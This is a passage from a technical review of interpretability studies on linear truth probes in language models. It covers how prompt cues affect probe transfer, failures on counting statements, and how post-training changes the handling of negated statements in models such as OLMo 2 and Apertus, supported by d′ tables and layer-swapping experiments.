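The question has little effect unless the text also ends with a cue to answer, but the cue has some effect without the question. A likely reason is that the cue moves the probe from the period at the end of the statement about Paris to the position after "Answer:", where the model is about to produce a verdict. The activation there may hold the verdict as well as, or instead of, the information it is based on. So part of the effect that Poulis and colleagues attribute to instructions comes from where the probe reads.

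Probes can still transfer when their directions are nearly orthogonal, as Ying and colleagues showed with their corrected cosine. Poulis and colleagues therefore also tested the probes trained without a prompt on activations recorded with the question. Performance dropped sharply at only some layers for affirmative and negated statements, but at all layers for statements that require counting.

Adding a question can also improve transfer. A probe trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simple kinds of city statement at layer 25 without a prompt, and 1.0 with questions that asked for a judgment. For a probe trained on equations with two operations, transfer was weak without a prompt and rose to 0.96 with one. The Llama models showed this pattern, but in the two Gemma models the gain was larger for probes trained on counting statements, so the benefit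 of a question may depend on the model family.

Other kinds of context also change the truth direction. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that the directions for statements with and without added context were nearly orthogonal in the early layers of four models and then converged. They were closest near layer 15 in the Llama and Mistral models and between layers 20 and 25 in the smaller Qwen and SmolLM models. A detector for chatbot answers should therefore be trained on text that ends the way those answers do, at a layer where the prompt affects the direction least. Both requirements apply even when the training set balances affirmative and negated sentences.

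### Transfer to conjunctions, but not to counting

The probe trained on affirmative statements worked on conjunctions but not on statements that require counting over five cities. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on an easier kind of counting, over lists of two cities, on which probes are almost perfect. On lists of five, this probe had an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five.

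The test set had 600 statements, so an AUROC of 0.57 is probably a little better than chance, but useless for classification. A newly trained probe's performance fell when the list reached three cities, and fell very little more with four or five. This suggests that the number of names is not itself the problem.

The model may not need to count when a list has only two cities. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" is true if both cities are in France, so the model can treat it as a conjunction. The two-city probe's failure on lists of five could therefore mean either that the probe adds up matching pairs of names or that the model has trouble counting.

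Poulis and colleagues argue that the model can do the harder task, since a linear probe separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.82. This shows that some information is present, but the model could still judge many statements wrongly. A probe for what the model represents as true could not match the labels on those statements. They also acknowledge that the difference in length between the long and short statements is a possible confound.

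Probes trained on equations with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three, so the failure to generalize to more steps is not specific to counting cities. Transfer to the harder factual tasks failed in all four models, whether or not the prompt contained a question.

### Negated statements before and after post-training

Poulis and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models, so their layer-by-layer results don't show what the models were like before that training. Laubrock compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 3 (4B and 12B), Qwen3 8B, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B. The negated statements came in 748 pairs, each with one true and one false statement about the same city. The prompt asked whether the statement was true or false and ended with "Answer:".

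The first measurement was a logistic regression probe that read the last token two thirds of the way through the network. It was trained on negated statements and tested on held-out pairs. The second was the model's own answer, measured by how much more probable it made "True" than "False". Averaging over both orders removed any preference for the option named first.

Laubrock reports both as d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from psychology:

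d′ = √2 · z(AUROC).

The function z converts a probability into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means chance-level separation, and a negative d′ means the separation is inverted. The formula would give infinity for a perfect ranking, so Laubrock caps the AUROC just below 1, which limits d′ to 4.54 for 748 pairs. Like AUROC, d′ does not depend on the cutoff, so a model that nearly always outputs "False" can still have a high d′ if its outputs favour "False" less strongly on true statements.

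| Model | Probe, base | Probe, post-trained | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes scored at or near the maximum in every model, before and after post-training, but the models' answers did not always. Post-training greatly improved the answers in OLMo 2, Apertus and both Gemma models, left them perfect in Qwen3 and made them slightly worse in OLMo 3. The base results for Gemma are less reliable because the base models assigned only about a fifth to a third of the probability to the words "True" and "False".

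Laubrock then applied a probe trained on affirmative city statements to the negated ones in OLMo 2 and Apertus. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, changed the sign of the result in both models.

| Model | d′, base | AUROC, base | d′, fine-tuned | AUROC, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.28 | 0.18 | +0.69 | 0.69 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −1.43 | 0.16 | +3.05 | 0.98 |

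Two thirds of the way through these 32-layer models is about layer 21, well past the point where the affirmative probe recovered in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Reading a later layer therefore does not reliably avoid inversion in a base model.

### What the perfect probes leave open

Laubrock concludes that the base models had combined the fact with the negation but did not use the result in their answers. The probes' perfect scores don't establish this, because the probes were trained and tested only on negated statements. They could have succeeded by detecting how strongly the terms in a statement are associated and labeling weak associations true. Training one probe on both affirmative and negated statements would be a better test.

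If Apertus's base model had answered by association alone, its d′ would have been about as negative on negated statements as it was positive on affirmative ones, where every version scored at least 4.38. Its d′ on negated statements was only −0.88, so something weakened the association signal. For OLMo 2's base model, d′ on negated statements was positive. Both models therefore registered the negation to some extent, whether or not they represented the truth of the whole statement.

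The prompt also matters, because these probes read the token after "Answer:" and may detect the answer the model is about to give. In the fine-tuned OLMo 2 and Apertus models, the truth direction for negated statements had a cosine of 1.0 with the direction along which the answers varied. A probe trained on affirmative statements may therefore have learned to recognize a coming "True", and would start to work on negated statements once the model answered them correctly. This cannot fully explain the results for the OLMo 2 base model, where the affirmative probe was inverted but the answers were not. Repeating the test at the period of a statement given without the prompt would show how much of the change depends on asking the model for an answer.

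### A direction that hardly moves can still change sign

An earlier comparison found much less change. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) computed mass-mean truth directions for the base, fine-tuned and fully post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The cosines between the three versions' directions were high, and using one version's direction to change another's answers also worked well.

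These findings are compatible with a change of sign on negated statements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that truth has strength a = 0.9 and association b = 1.1 in a base model, and that post-training swaps the two values. The mass-mean direction for affirmative statements changes from (0.9, 1.1) to (1.1, 0.9), and the cosine between them is 0.98. But a² − b² changes from −0.4 to +0.4, so the probe goes from labelling true negated statements false and false ones true to labelling both correctly. A high cosine between a base model and its assistant version does not guarantee that a probe will classify negated statements the same way in both.

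The changes in OLMo 2 and Apertus may still have been larger than this. When Laubrock moved last-token probes between base and post-trained versions, the probes generally lost 0.5 to 1.1 in d′ in the upper third of the network, averaged over several truth and review judgments. Du and colleagues studied a different model, Llama, whose base version may have needed less correction.

### Where fine-tuning makes the difference

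The base and fine-tuned versions of a model have the same architecture, so one can build a hybrid from the lower layers of one and the upper layers of the other. Laubrock built such hybrids for OLMo 2 and Apertus and tested them on 300 pairs of negated statements, for which the highest possible d′ is 4.15. The table shows the d′ of the hybrids' answers.

| Layers from the base model | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
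|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 3.20 | 4.15 |
| First 8 | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| First 16 | 0.38 | −0.94 |
| All 32 (base model) | 0.63 | −0.87 |

Replacing the first 8 layers with base layers did no harm, but replacing the first 16 removed all of the improvement. In Apertus, replacing the first 12 removed most of it, leaving a d′ of 1.33. The reverse hybrid, with 12 fine-tuned layers below 20 base layers, answered as well as the fully fine-tuned model. The weights in layers 9 to 16 therefore seem to matter most. These are also roughly the layers where t_G overtakes t_P in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and where Zhou and colleagues saw the meaning of "not" reach the last token.

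A hybrid shows which layers matter but not which part of the text. To find that out, Laubrock ran both versions of the model on the same prompt and copied activations from one into the other, at a chosen layer and only for certain tokens. If copying from the fine-tuned model raised the base model's d′ from 0.34 to 2.59, and the fine-tuned model's own d′ was 3.09, the copy transferred (2.59 − 0.34) / (3.09 − 0.34), or 82%, of the improvement.

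Those are the actual figures for OLMo 2 when the activations over the statement itself were copied at layer 12. The base model's remaining 20 layers could use these activations without further help. At layer 16, the statement's activations transferred only 33%, while those after the statement transferred 97%. The improved information seems to arise in the statement and then move to the end of the prompt.

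In Apertus, the statement's activations never transferred more than 23% of the improvement, but those after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. The statement's activations transferred at most 19% in the 4B Gemma model and 45% in the 12B one. Gemma 3 12B was also unusual in that the question and instruction before the statement carried 90% of the improvement at layer 16 of 48. In all four models, the difference was in the tokens after the statement from about the middle of the network onward.

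These experiments limit the claim in the paper's title. In Apertus, fine-tuning mostly changed what happened after the model had read the statement, which fits the idea that the model had been using an existing representation incorrectly when it answered. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning changed the representation of the statement itself. It did so even when Laubrock put the statement before the question, so that the model processed the statement before being asked to judge it. In that setup, the fine-tuned statement activations transferred 75% at layer 12.

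However, copying at layer 16 shows only where the difference is by that layer, not where the model computed it. The tokens after the statement have taken in information from it at every earlier layer, and a copy over those tokens moves all of that information.

Nobody knows what in the fine-tuning data produced the improvement. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false among the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, and estimated about 2,300 among the 3.7 million for Apertus. In a separate experiment, adding 1,994 correctly labeled examples taught OLMo 2 to distinguish human-written from AI-written news articles, so a few thousand examples can have a large effect. But nobody has retrained the models without the true-or-false requests.

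### Is the probe, the layer or the model at fault?

Levinstein and Herrmann blamed the probes for the failure on "not", some of their readers blamed the choice of layer, and Bao and colleagues blamed the models. The 2026 experiments tested these factors separately, and each one mattered. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on the same sentences ranked negated statements backwards at one layer but not at another. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, with the same training sentences and relative depth, this inversion appeared in the base models but not in the fine-tuned ones. At a single layer of those base models, a probe trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones backwards, while a probe trained on negated statements ranked them perfectly.

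The two-direction account can explain all three results. The model and the layer determine which of t_G and t_P is longer. Whether this affects a probe depends on its training data, and a probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements might work even where t_P is longer.

Neither study reports a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements together at a point where the affirmative probe inverts. The 9% share for t_G at layer 7 suggests that such a probe could find some signal there, and Vicidomini's general direction succeeded in a small model whose affirmative probe was inverted. For the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the published results don't show whether t_G is weak or missing. The statements and code are public, so this would be easy to test.

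The base-model results also offer another explanation for Levinstein and Herrmann's original failure. They probed LLaMA 30b, a base model, near the end of the network. In two newer base models, inversion persists two thirds of the way through the network, so it may also have caused the failure in LLaMA 30b, even if the layers they probed were not too late. But not all base models behave this way, since Marks and Tegmark saw the axes align in the later layers of LLaMA-2-13B.

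Capability in the sense of size or general knowledge can't explain the change in OLMo 2 and Apertus, since fine-tuning doesn't change a model's size and builds on the same pretraining. Bao and colleagues found that base and post-trained models passed almost the same number of topics. Their pass mark of 0.5 may have hidden improvements, and the Llama models they tested may have had less room to improve.

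A model can also complete negated prompts wrongly because its later layers favor words associated with the negated term. Zhou and colleagues found that six models completed only 45% to 58% of negated prompts correctly, although negation nearly always shifted their preferences in the right direction. Disabling attention at the last token from some middle or late layer onward raised Llama-3.1's accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8%. Apertus doesn't fit this pattern, because the upper 20 layers of its base model gave correct verdicts once the 12 layers below them came from the fine-tuned model. Errors on negation can thus arise in different parts of different models, and we can't tell from them whether a truth probe would fail.

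Both studies used small models and very uniform sentences. The largest model has 9 billion parameters in one study and 12 billion in the other, and the negated statements in both have the form "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Neither study tests "Paris lies outside Australia", a double negative or a denial in the middle of a longer answer. Results from one template can reverse on other sentences, as in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026), where disabling a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 made a small model less sensitive to "not" in template sentences but slightly more sensitive in natural ones.
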